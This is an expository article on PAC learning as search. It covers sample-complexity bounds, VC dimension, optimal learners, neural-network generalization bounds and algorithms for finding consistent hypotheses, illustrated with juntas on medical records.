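# PAC learning as search: how many examples it needs, when the search is tractable, and what must be assumed about the distribution

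## What PAC learning is and how it becomes a search problem

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples, introduced in Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). An algorithm, the learner, receives inputs with their correct labels and must produce a rule that labels most new inputs correctly. Valiant wanted to know which kinds of rule a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps, without anyone programming the rule into it. Formal theories of learning already existed, including Gold's inductive inference, which grew out of computability theory, and Vapnik's statistical theory (Servedio 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). Valiant added a single definition that limits both the data and the computing time.

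### The parts of the model

Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, illustrate the setting with medical records. Each input x is one patient's record, a string of n bits that each answer a yes-or-no question about the patient. The label is 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 otherwise. The target function, or concept, is the unknown function f that maps records to labels. The learner can't make up a patient and check whether they have the disease, so it has to learn from the patients who turn up.

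Learning requires some regularity in the labels. Servedio points out that if a fresh coin toss decided each label, no learner could predict the next. The model therefore assumes that f belongs to a known set of functions, called the concept class. Suppose that the records have 100 bits and that the disease depends on only three of them, but nobody knows which three or how they combine. A k-junta is a function of many variables whose value depends on at most k of them, so f is a 3-junta, and the concept class is the set of all 3-juntas on 100 variables. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), Blum and Langley posed the problem of learning juntas in 1994. The problem isolates a difficulty common to most learning tasks, a large number of irrelevant variables, of which there are 97 here.

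Each example is a pair (x, f(x)), where x is a patient record drawn independently from some probability distribution D. David Poole and Alan Mackworth note in the *Probably Approximately Correct Learning* section of their textbook that an adversary who picked the examples could withhold every one that separates a good rule from a bad one. With random examples, such a misleading sample is possible but unlikely.

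The learner's answer is a hypothesis h, another function from records to labels. Its error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new draw from the same distribution:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D.

Error thus depends on D. A hypothesis that uses the right three bits but mislabels one of their eight possible settings has error 1/8 if all records are equally likely, and error close to zero if almost no patient has that setting.

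The learner is allowed an error of up to ε, and it may fail to meet that limit with probability up to δ. Some error must be allowed because identifying f exactly could require examples of every rare kind of record. Some chance of failure must be allowed because a sample can be unlucky. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the example of a newcomer to an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty. If every papaya the newcomer tries happens to be bad, the rule "no papaya is tasty" fits the sample perfectly but is wrong about 70% of the fruit.

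### Valiant's definition

In the modern definition, an algorithm PAC learns a concept class if, for every target f in the class, every distribution D over the inputs and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below a fixed polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. For classes whose members vary in size, such as logical formulas of different lengths, the polynomial also depends on the size of the target.

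The first of the definition's two conditions is that the same algorithm must succeed under every distribution, which is why the standard model is also called distribution-free PAC. Servedio's reason for this condition is that a designer often knows little about the circumstances in which a learner will have to work. The condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the distribution that supplies the examples also determines the error, so a learner loses little by misclassifying a kind of record that rarely appears in its examples. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes after training. Valiant (2013) accepts in *Probably Approximately Correct* that nobody should expect good generalization if the world suddenly changes.

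The other condition is polynomial time, and it also limits the data, since an algorithm cannot read more examples than it has steps.

Valiant's 1984 definition differed from the modern one in several details. The learner could call a routine that supplied only positive examples (inputs with label 1), and for some classes it could also ask an oracle whether a particular input was positive. Inputs could leave some variables undetermined. The hypothesis could miss a few positive inputs but could never accept a negative one. A single parameter h set both ε and δ to 1/h, though Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later work mostly uses random examples with both labels and every variable specified, but the two conditions are unchanged.

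### Minimizing a quantity nobody can see

The idea that learning is a kind of search is older than the PAC model. *An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem* (Mitchell, 1979) sorted the learning programs of the time by their search strategies. A search needs a set of candidates and a quantity to minimize. For a PAC learner, that quantity is error, which depends on D and f. The learner has access to neither, so it cannot compute the error directly.

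It does have the sample. For any candidate h the learner can count mistakes on the m examples it has drawn, and the fraction of mistakes serves as a visible stand-in for the hidden error:

training error(h) = (number of examples that h labels wrongly) / m.

Empirical risk minimization returns the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the examples. It can fail if the candidates are unrestricted. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that memorizes the sample, giving each input it has seen the correct label and every other input the label 0. Suppose the task is to predict whether a fruit is tasty from its colour and softness. If half of all fruit is tasty, and colour and softness vary continuously so that no exact combination ever recurs, this predictor makes no mistakes on the examples but has a true error of 1/2, the same as guessing. The remedy is to fix a restricted search space,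 or hypothesis class, before looking at the data, and to minimize only over that.

For the medical records, the obvious search space is the concept class. Each candidate consists of three variables and a truth table that assigns a label to each of their 2³ = 8 settings. There are (100 × 99 × 98)/6 = 161,700 ways to choose the variables and 2⁸ = 256 truth tables, which makes 41,395,200 candidates.

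This list contains repeats, because a function that depends only on the first bit appears under each of the 4,851 triples that include that bit. Without the repeats, there are 35,300,302 functions. Mitchell's later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, also separates descriptions from functions. Its toy problem, about the days on which a man enjoys his favourite water sport, has 5,120 descriptions but only 973 functions. For juntas, the repeats hardly affect the number of examples a search needs, because that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

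Beretta and colleagues call this search the "obvious algorithm". It draws the sample, removes every candidate that disagrees with an example, and returns any candidate that remains. A candidate that agrees with every example seen is called a consistent hypothesis. The junta problem always has at least one, since the target is itself a candidate and the labels come from it.

That last step assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that the target is in the search space. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, so no rule based on colour and softness gets every label right. Agnostic learning drops the assumption. D becomes a distribution over labelled pairs, and the learner must return a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best candidate in the space. If the disease depends on four bits and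 the best 3-junta has an error of 10%, an agnostic learner with ε = 5% succeeds if it returns a function with an error of at most 15%. Empirical risk minimization stays the same, except that the candidate it chooses may now mislabel some of the training examples.

### Learners that skip the list or leave it

In the search formulation, the goal is to find a candidate that fits the examples as well as any other in the space, by any method. Many good learners do this without going through the candidates one by one. For example, there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions on 100 variables (functions such as "bit 4 is 1 and bit 9 is 0"), or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to list. The elimination algorithm in Servedio's survey starts with the AND of all 100 variables and their negations, then deletes each one that is false in some positive example. One pass through the sample leaves a consistent hypothesis.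 This still counts as search in Mitchell's terms, because the algorithm moves from the most specific candidate towards more general ones, without having to examine the rest.

The answer may also come from outside the concept class. A proper learner must return a member of the class, as Valiant required in 1984. An improper learner may return any function that is quick to compute. The freedom is useful when the concept class is awkward to search. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each an AND of variables or their negations. The two-term formula (a AND b) OR (c AND d) is equivalent to

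(a OR c) AND (a OR d) AND (b OR c) AND (b OR d),

and every two-term DNF formula becomes an AND of two-literal clauses in the same way. If the learner treats each possible clause as a new variable, elimination quickly finds an AND of clauses that fits the sample. The result may not be expressible with two terms at all, but its error is small, and error is all that the definition measures. The learner has searched a space larger than the concept class, and the larger space was easier to search.

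An improper learner could return the raw sample with an instruction to run the whole search whenever someone asks for a label, and so appear to finish instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David rule this out by requiring that labelling a new input take no longer than training did. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) counts evaluation time in the same way.

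### Polynomial time, NP and randomness

With three relevant variables out of n, the number of candidates grows roughly as n³, so checking them all takes polynomial time. With ten relevant variables out of 100, there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose the variables. If the number of relevant variables k grows with n, the number of candidates grows faster than any polynomial. Cleverer methods may not help much, since Vardi proves, under a strong form of a standard cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time learner exists once k grows somewhat faster than log log n.

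These results use terms from complexity theory. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the input length.

NP is the set of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. A proposed setting is easy to check, even though finding one may be hard. Deciding whether the search space contains a candidate that agrees with all the given examples is also in NP whenever candidates have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate, because such a candidate is itself the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists expect that the two sets are not equal, but the question is still open.

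RP is the counterpart of P for randomized algorithms. A problem is in RP if some polynomial-time randomized algorithm always answers "no" when the right answer is no, and answers "yes" at least half the time when the right answer is yes. Twenty independent runs reduce the chance of missing a "yes" to below one in a million. RP contains P and is contained in NP. RP is a more natural standard than P for a PAC learner, which works from random draws and is allowed to fail occasionally.

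An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in NP in a single step. With one, a learner can find a consistent junta among the 41 million candidates by asking 26 questions. It numbers the candidates in binary, which takes 26 bits, and asks whether some consistent candidate has a number that begins with 0. The answer fixes the first bit, and the learner fixes each later bit in the same way, keeping the bits already found. The method works for any class whose members have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate, and if P equalled NP, an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm could replace the oracle. In 1984 Valiant suggested investigating whether P = NP would make all interesting classes learnable. It would for classes of this kind, since they need only a polynomial number of examples.

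Designing a learner as a search usually starts with choosing a search space, which must be large enough to contain the target or something close to it. The size of the space determines how many examples to draw. The designer then needs a way to run the search, either by going through the whole list or by a shortcut like elimination. If none of these is fast enough, the designer has to ask whether any polynomial-time method could exist for the class. Valiant's definition requires the learner to work for every distribution, so a designer who cannot find a fast search that does so may have to assume something about the distribution.

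## How many examples the search needs

A learner that returns a consistent hypothesis can fail only if a hypothesis with a large error happens to agree with every example in the sample. This becomes less likely with more examples and more likely with more candidate hypotheses, so the number of examples needed depends on the size of the search space.

### Finite search spaces

Suppose we are searching for a 3-junta on 100-bit medical records, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A single candidate whose error is above ε agrees with the target on a random record with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it agrees with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With 93 examples, this is less than 1%. A doctor who wrote down one rule before seeing any data could therefore test it on 93 records. If the rule were wrong about more than 5% of patients, it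 would get all 93 right less than 1% of the time.

A search needs more than 93 examples because it tests many candidates, and any of them could fit the examples by chance. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of 20 records. Each 3-junta matches all 20 labels with probability 2^(−20). There are about 35 million 3-juntas, so on average 34 of them fit perfectly.

The union bound accounts for this. It states that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If |H| is the number of candidates, then

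Pr[some candidate with error above ε fits all m examples] ≤ |H| · e^(−εm).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Servedio credits this bound to a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. For the 41,395,200 candidates of the junta search, ln|H| is 17.5 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so 443 examples are enough. Counting repeated functions only once reduces the number to 440. The bound does not depend on the distribution D, so the count holds for any population of patients.

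Because of the logarithms, some changes to the problem require few extra examples. Doubling the number of bits in each record to 200 raises the count only to 485. Reducing the allowed chance of failure from one in 100 to one in a million adds 184 examples. Lowering the error limit from 5% to 1% has a larger effect, multiplying the count by five, to 2,215.

Adding relevant variables also requires many more examples. For 10-juntas on 1,000 variables, the formula gives 15,367. Here ln|H| is about 764. The choice of the ten variables contributes only 54, and the truth table, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, contributes the other 710.

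These numbers are sufficient, but a favourable distribution can need far fewer examples. If all records are equally likely, two different 3-juntas disagree on at least one record in eight. By the same union bound, 165 examples then identify the target exactly with probability 99%. Exact identification needs at least 26 examples under any distribution, because each label gives at most one bit of information and there are more than 2²⁵ functions to tell apart.

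### When no candidate is perfect

In the agnostic setting every candidate may make mistakes on the sample, so the learner has to compare error rates. It can trust the comparison if every candidate's training error is close to its true error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the probability of a large gap for one candidate fixed in advance:

Pr[|training error(h) − error(h)| > t] ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

Choose t = ε/2 and apply the union bound to all the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every training error is then within ε/2 of the truth, provided that

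m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

Under that condition, empirical risk minimization returns a candidate whose true error is at most ε above the best candidate's. This is because the returned candidate's training error is no higher than the best candidate's, and each of the two training errors is off by at most ε/2. For the 3-junta, the count is 18,270 examples, about 41 times as many as in the realizable case.

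The number of examples now grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the realizable case a single mistake eliminates a candidate, and a candidate with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. In the agnostic case even the best rule may make mistakes, so one mistake doesn't eliminate a candidate. The learner has to compare error rates, for example to tell a rule with a 15% error from one with a 10% error. On 100 examples, the observed error rate of the 10% rule has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. This shrinks only as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

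The table gives the counts from the two formulas at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Search space | Candidates | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-juntas on 100 variables | 4 × 10⁷ | 443 | 18,270 |
| Conjunctions on 100 variables | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 2,290 | 92,128 |
| 10-juntas on 1,000 variables | 5 × 10³³¹ | 15,367 | 615,208 |
| All Boolean functions on 30 variables | 2^(2³⁰) | 14.9 billion | 595 billion |

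The realizable figure in the last row comes from the textbook section *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*. A learner that searches all Boolean functions on 30 variables has no guarantee until it has drawn many times more examples than the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs. Conjunctions on the same variables need only 752 examples.

### Occam's principle

The quantity ln|H| is a measure of description length. If b bits are enough to write down any candidate, there are at most 2^b candidates, and the realizable bound becomes

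m ≥ (1/ε)(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

At ε = 0.05, each additional bit of description requires about 14 more examples. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but it does not assume that simple rules are more likely to be true. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so there are fewer chances for a bad rule with a short description to fit the sample by luck. Fitting the sample is therefore stronger evidence for a rule when its description is short.

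The principle holds only if the designer fixes the description language before seeing the data. Otherwise, the designer could assign a one-bit description to the rule that memorizes the sample.

By this count, very rich classes need few examples. Servedio's example is the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Each circuit has a description of polynomial length, so a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class, although finding a circuit consistent with them may take far too long.

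It is also possible to drop the sharp limit on description length. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a bound in which the designer gives every candidate h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Each candidate receives the share P(h) of the allowed failure probability δ, and Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all candidates at once,

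error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Equal weights on a finite list reproduce the finite bound, up to constants. Unequal weights allow an infinite list, where each candidate's guarantee depends on its own weight, not on the number of candidates. If the weights are badly chosen, the bound still holds but is loose.

Choosing a prompt for a language model shows how much the weights assigned to candidates can matter. There are |V|^L possible prompts of L tokens from a vocabulary V. With 50,000 tokens and prompts of length 20, the agnostic formula requires about 177,000 labelled examples at ε = 0.05. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that bounds with uninformative weights can become useless, especially for small samples, and uses more informative ones. For example, the designer could weight each prompt by its probability under a language model. A fluent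 prompt with probability e^(−60) would then contribute 60 to the bound, compared with 216 under equal weights.

### Infinite search spaces and the VC dimension

Many natural search spaces are infinite. Suppose that a papaya is tasty if its colour and softness both lie within certain ranges. Each possible rule is an axis-aligned rectangle in the plane, and there are infinitely many of them, so a union bound over all rectangles is useless. But rectangles that contain the same papayas from a finite sample label that sample identically, so the number of examples needed depends on how many different labellings the class can produce, rather than on how many rectangles it contains.

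A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The simpler class of intervals, rules of the form "tasty if the softness is between a and b", has VC dimension 2. Intervals shatter any two papayas of different softness, because some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each papaya some interval contains only that one. They shatter no set of three, because an interval that contains the softest and the firmest also contains the one in between.

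The VC dimension of axis-aligned rectangles is 4. If four papayas are plotted in a diamond, with one at the top, one at the bottom and one on each side, then for every subset of them some rectangle contains exactly that subset. Among any five papayas, a set of at most four includes one with the highest and one with the lowest value of each measurement. Any rectangle that contains this set also contains every remaining papaya, so no rectangle can label a remaining papaya 0 and all the others 1.

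The VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable parameters. The class of rules "1 if sin(wx) is positive" has a single parameter w but shatters arbitrarily large sets, so its VC dimension is infinite. No finite number of examples is enough to learn such a class under every distribution.

Sauer's lemma shows what a finite VC dimension implies. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that the class realizes on m inputs. If the VC dimension is d and m is at least d, then

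Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Up to m = d the growth function doubles with each new input, and beyond that it grows only polynomially. Intervals realize 56 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, which is exactly the lemma's limit.

The proof is by induction. Remove one input x from the set of m. Each labelling of the other m − 1 inputs extends to x in one way or in both ways. The labellings that extend in both ways form a family of VC dimension at most d − 1, because adding x to any set that this family shatters gives a larger set that the whole class shatters. The number of labellings of m inputs is therefore at most the limit for m − 1 inputs and dimension d, plus the limit for m − 1 inputs and dimension d − 1. The sum of binomial coefficients follows by Pascal's rule.

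The proof turns a count of labellings into a learning guarantee by using a hypothetical second sample of m examples, called the "ghost" sample, which the learner never sees. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose that some candidate fits the training sample but has error above ε. On the ghost sample it will make at least εm/2 mistakes with probability at least 1/2, once m is at least 8/ε. The probability of a bad consistent candidate is thus at most twice the probability that some candidate makes no mistakes on the training sample and at least εm/2 on the ghost sample.
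2. Fix the 2m inputs and randomize only which of them belong to which sample. Only the labellings of these 2m inputs now matter, and there are at most Π(2m) of them.
3. If a labelling contains k mistakes, the probability that all k fall in the ghost sample is at most 2^(−k).

A union bound over the labellings gives the form of the result in *Tuning without Peeking* (2025):

Pr[some consistent candidate has error above ε] ≤ 2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2).

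By Sauer's lemma, Π(2m) grows no faster than m^d, while the last factor shrinks exponentially in m, so the product eventually falls below any δ > 0. For rectangles with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this happens at 2,042 examples.

In 1989 Blumer and his three co-authors proved that for a class of VC dimension d, any learner that returns a consistent hypothesis succeeds with a number of examples of order

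(1/ε)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, also credits Vapnik (1982) with this bound. The factor ln(1/ε) comes from the growth function, because the logarithm of (2em/d)^d is roughly d ln(1/ε) when m ≈ d/ε.

General bounds of this kind are loose for particular classes. For rectangles, a learner can return the smallest rectangle around the tasty papayas it has seen, which lies inside the true one. If four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle each have probability ε/4, and each contains an example, the part the learner misses has probability at most ε. The probability that m examples leave some strip empty is at most 4e^(−εm/4). For ε = 0.05, this is below 1% when m is at least 480.

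Hanneke quotes two lower bounds on the number of examples, which hold for every learner when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved a bound of (d − 1)/(32ε), using a distribution under which most points of a shattered set rarely appear. Blumer and co-authors proved a bound of ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ). For rectangles, the larger bound is 88 examples. Together, the bounds show that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which is the 1989 upper bound without the factor ln(1/ε).

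### Which learners are optimal

For a learner that returns an arbitrary consistent hypothesis, the extra logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose there are 19 equally likely kinds of record, and the class consists of the rules that label at most one kind 1. Its VC dimension is 1. Let the target label everything 0. The learner might always choose a rule that labels an unseen kind 1. This hypothesis is consistent, and its error is 1/19, or 5.3%, until all 19 kinds have appeared, which takes 67 draws on average. With N kinds, this takes about N ln N draws, and the ln N is the logarithm in the bound. As *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) notes, Auer and Ortner showed in 2007 that empirical risk minimization cannot avoid this factor in general.

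Majority voting removes the logarithmic factor from the upper bound. Hans Simon analysed a learner that trains several consistent classifiers on separate samples and returns their majority vote, which is wrong only where at least half of them are wrong. If one classifier has error e, about em of m fresh examples fall in the region where it errs, and a second classifier that fits those examples will be right on most of that region. The probability that both err on the same input is therefore much smaller than e. Simon's bound replaced the logarithm with a function that grows extremely slowly. Hanneke then eliminated that function by training the voters on overlapping subsamples, chosen recursively so that each voter sees much more data. His upper bound matches the lower bound, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor.

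The majority vote of several rectangles is usually not a rectangle, so Hanneke's learner is improper. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) compares the sample complexity of proper and improper learning. For some classes, a proper learner cannot avoid the logarithmic factor, no matter how it chooses among the consistent candidates.

Later work has mostly looked for simpler optimal learners. Hanneke's construction needs a polynomial number of subsamples, each of linear size. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a standard heuristic from 1996, is also optimal. Bagging trains a classifier on each of several random subsamples of the data and takes a vote, and a logarithmic number of subsamples is enough. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) reduced the training time to nearly linear in the number of examples by running the underlying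 learner only on small subsamples.

The simplest scheme is to split the sample into three equal blocks, train any consistent classifier on each, and let the three vote. Researchers conjectured in 2024 that this is optimal, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved it. With n examples, the error of the vote is at most

10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ.

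"Optimal" here refers only to the rate of growth, and the constant is very large. For rectangles at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this guarantee requires about 1.7 billion examples, while an explicit version of the 1989 bound, quoted in the same paper, requires 3,983. The new guarantee is smaller only when ln(13/ε) exceeds about a million, which makes ε far smaller than any application is likely to need. The constant comes from the proof, and the vote itself may need far fewer examples. The result still shows that splitting the data three ways is enough to remove the logarithm.

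Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, prove the optimal rate by a different argument. They draw n pairs of examples, train a learner on one example from each pair, and measure how much information its mistakes on all 2n examples give about which ones it was trained on. For a consistent learner, this information can be as large as order d ln n. For a randomized vote of five learners trained on separate parts of the sample, it is of order d, which implies an average error of order d/n.

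In the agnostic case empirical risk minimization is already optimal in the standard sense. It needs a number of examples of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, note that no learner can do better in general. This statement covers the worst case, in which even the best candidate has a substantial error. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, found the optimal rate for every value L* of the best candidate's error. Up to constants, their learner exceeds L* by at most

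√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

Solving for n gives one term proportional to L*/ε² and another proportional to 1/ε. The first term therefore dominates only when L*, the best candidate's error, is larger than ε. If the best candidate is expected to be wrong 0.1% of the time and an additional 1% is allowed, the search needs about as many examples as in the realizable case. Empirical risk minimization falls short of this rate by logarithmic factors.

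The number of examples can grow as 1/ε² even when the labels contain no noise. Ben-David and colleagues study the case in which each input has one fixed label but the labelling rule lies outside the search space, as when a disease depends on four bits and the learner searches 3-juntas. Their learner memorizes the labels in the sample and uses empirical risk minimization for all other inputs. Let K be the largest number of inputs on which two candidates disagree. If K is finite, the number of examples grows as 1/ε again, multiplied by a factor of about K^(1/3)d^(2/3). If K is infinite, the 1/ε² term remains. The gain is confined to small problems, because two 3-juntas on 100 bits can disagree on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, which makes K^(1/3) more than ten billion.

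### A measurability condition

The ghost-sample proof uses the probability that some candidate fits the sample but has a large error. If there are uncountably many candidates, this event may not be measurable, and then it has no probability. The 1989 theorem therefore assumes that the class is "well-behaved", a technical measurability condition.

Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) show in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* that the condition is necessary. Their inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1. The class contains the empty set, the whole interval, and an increasing chain of sets that each have probability zero under a certain distribution. Because any two sets in the class are nested, the class shatters no pair of points, and its VC dimension is 1. The chain is so long, however, that every measurable set containing Y, the union of the chain's sets, has probability 1.

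The learner returns the first set in the chain that contains all the positive examples, or the whole interval if no set does. This hypothesis is always consistent with the sample. If the target is the whole interval, every example is positive. Whenever the sample then lies inside Y, the learner returns a set of probability zero, which misclassifies almost every new input. At every sample size, any measurable event that contains all such samples has probability 1. So no number of examples is enough for this learner.

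Blumer and co-authors had given an example of this kind, but they needed the Continuum Hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. The new construction uses only the standard axioms. It shows that one consistent learner fails, but a different learner might still succeed on the same class.

The exception doesn't matter in practice. The event has a probability for intervals and rectangles, and for any class that a digital computer can represent, because such a class is countable.

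### Large neural networks

A much more serious limitation is that neural networks have very large VC dimensions. For networks with W weights and L layers whose units compute max(0, x), *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that, up to constant factors, the VC dimension is at most WL ln W and some networks reach WL ln(W/L). For practical shapes the two expressions have the same order, so the VC dimension can be many times the number of weights.

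*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the standard bound to VGG18, an image-recognition network with about 45 million weights, and the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Even if the VC dimension were only as large as the number of weights, the bound would limit the gap between training error and true error to about 30. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. For a network with a hundred billion weights, the explicit version of the 1989 bound requires about 89 trillion independent labelled examples at ε = 0.05, far more than any labelled dataset contains.

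A better proof of the same kind of bound would not help much, because the lower bound is also large. With d = 45 million and ε = 0.05, for some distribution and some target in the class, every learner needs at least 28 million examples. Yet networks learn to read handwritten digits accurately from 60,000, so handwritten digits cannot be such a case. The VC count is a guarantee for the worst case, and practical problems can be much easier.

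Wilson argues that the weighted form of Occam's bound suits networks better because it depends on the trained network, not on everything the architecture could represent. To apply it, one trains a network, compresses it, and uses the size of the compressed file as its description length. A network that fits its data well and compresses to a small file has a guarantee on its error on new examples, however many weights it started with.

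With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below 1 only if the compressed file is smaller than about 22 kilobytes. The weights of VGG18 occupy about 180 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. For the bound to fall to 10 percentage points, the file would have to shrink to about 210 bytes.

Larger datasets allow larger files, and researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds even for language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with such bounds for small networks in 2017. In 2024 Lotfi and co-authors obtained them for large language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2. Those results apply to compressed or otherwise modified versions of the networks, whereas the 2025 paper gives bounds for the unmodified trained networks.

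A designer can use the finite and VC bounds before training to decide how many examples to collect. The compression bound depends on the size of the final network's file, which the designer can measure only after the search is over.

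## How the search is carried out

Once the learner has drawn its sample, it must find a candidate that agrees with all the labelled examples, or establish that none exists. This computational task is the consistency problem for the class. There are 41 million candidates for 3-juntas on 100 variables and more than 10³³¹ for 10-juntas on 1,000, so a learner usually has to find a consistent one without checking every candidate. This is easy for some classes, but the number of candidates is a poor guide to which ones.

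### Four search procedures

The elimination algorithm for conjunctions starts with every literal (a variable or its negation) and deletes those that are false in some positive example. It ignores the negative examples, but the resulting hypothesis still classifies them correctly. The algorithm never deletes a literal in the target conjunction, because all of those are true in every positive example. Each negative example makes at least one of the target's literals false, and since the hypothesis contains that literal, the hypothesis is false on that example too. With 100 variables, the algorithm checks at most 200 literals per example.

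A halfspace, or linear threshold function, gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Medical risk scores often have this form, with points for each symptom and a diagnosis above a certain total. The learner must find the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the threshold t. Each example gives a linear inequality. If a patient with the record 101 has the disease, then w₁ + w₃ ≥ t, and if a patient with the record 011 does not, then w₂ + w₃ < t. Any weights and threshold that satisfy all the inequalities give a consistent halfspace, and finding them is a linear programming problem. There are infinitely many halfspaces, so the VC dimension replaces the count of candidates. It is n + 1, so for 100 variables the ghost-sample bound requires about 46,000 examples.

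Linear programming has had polynomial-time algorithms since Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic steps they take grows with the number of digits in the data. In his 2025 survey, Servedio called it a famous open question whether an algorithm could avoid this. OpenAI released one, found with AI, on 24 November 2026 (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*; Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). This matters little for records made of bits, but when the inputs are precise measurements, the number of steps no longer has to grow with the number of digits.

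A parity function picks a subset of the variables and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Let sᵢ be 1 if the subset includes variable i, and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns sᵢ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the records 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 0 and 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1,  s₂ + s₃ = 0,  s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 0, so the target is the parity of bits 2 and 3. Gaussian elimination solves systems with any number of variables in the same way, by subtracting equations from one another. With 100 variables, it subtracts at most 100 earlier equations from each new one.

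For juntas, the learner tries every set of k variables but does not have to try every truth table. For a given set of three variables, it sets up an empty table with eight entries, one for each setting of the three bits, and matches each example in the sample to its entry. If the entry is blank, the learner writes in the example's label, and if the entry holds the opposite label, the learner discards the set. If the learner reaches the end of the sample without discarding the set, the table gives a consistent junta, with any blank entries filled in arbitrarily. With 161,700 sets and 443 examples, this takes about 72 million look-ups, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

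The method also works when no candidate fits every example. In that case, the learner counts both labels under each entry, writes in the more common one, and keeps the set with the fewest mistakes. This takes about 3 billion look-ups with the 18,270 examples from the agnostic bound.

When ten of the 1,000 variables are relevant, the 15,367 examples needed are manageable, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ sets of variables, and checking them all takes about 4 × 10²⁷ look-ups. At 10¹⁸ a second, roughly the arithmetic speed of the largest supercomputers, that would take over a century. An eleventh relevant variable would multiply the number of look-ups by about 174. Discarding each set at its first contradiction can avoid many of the look-ups under some distributions, but if most patients have the same record, contradictions are rare and come late.

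The table compares the procedures at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Class | Candidates | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, 100 variables | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 2,290 | 458,000 checks of a literal |
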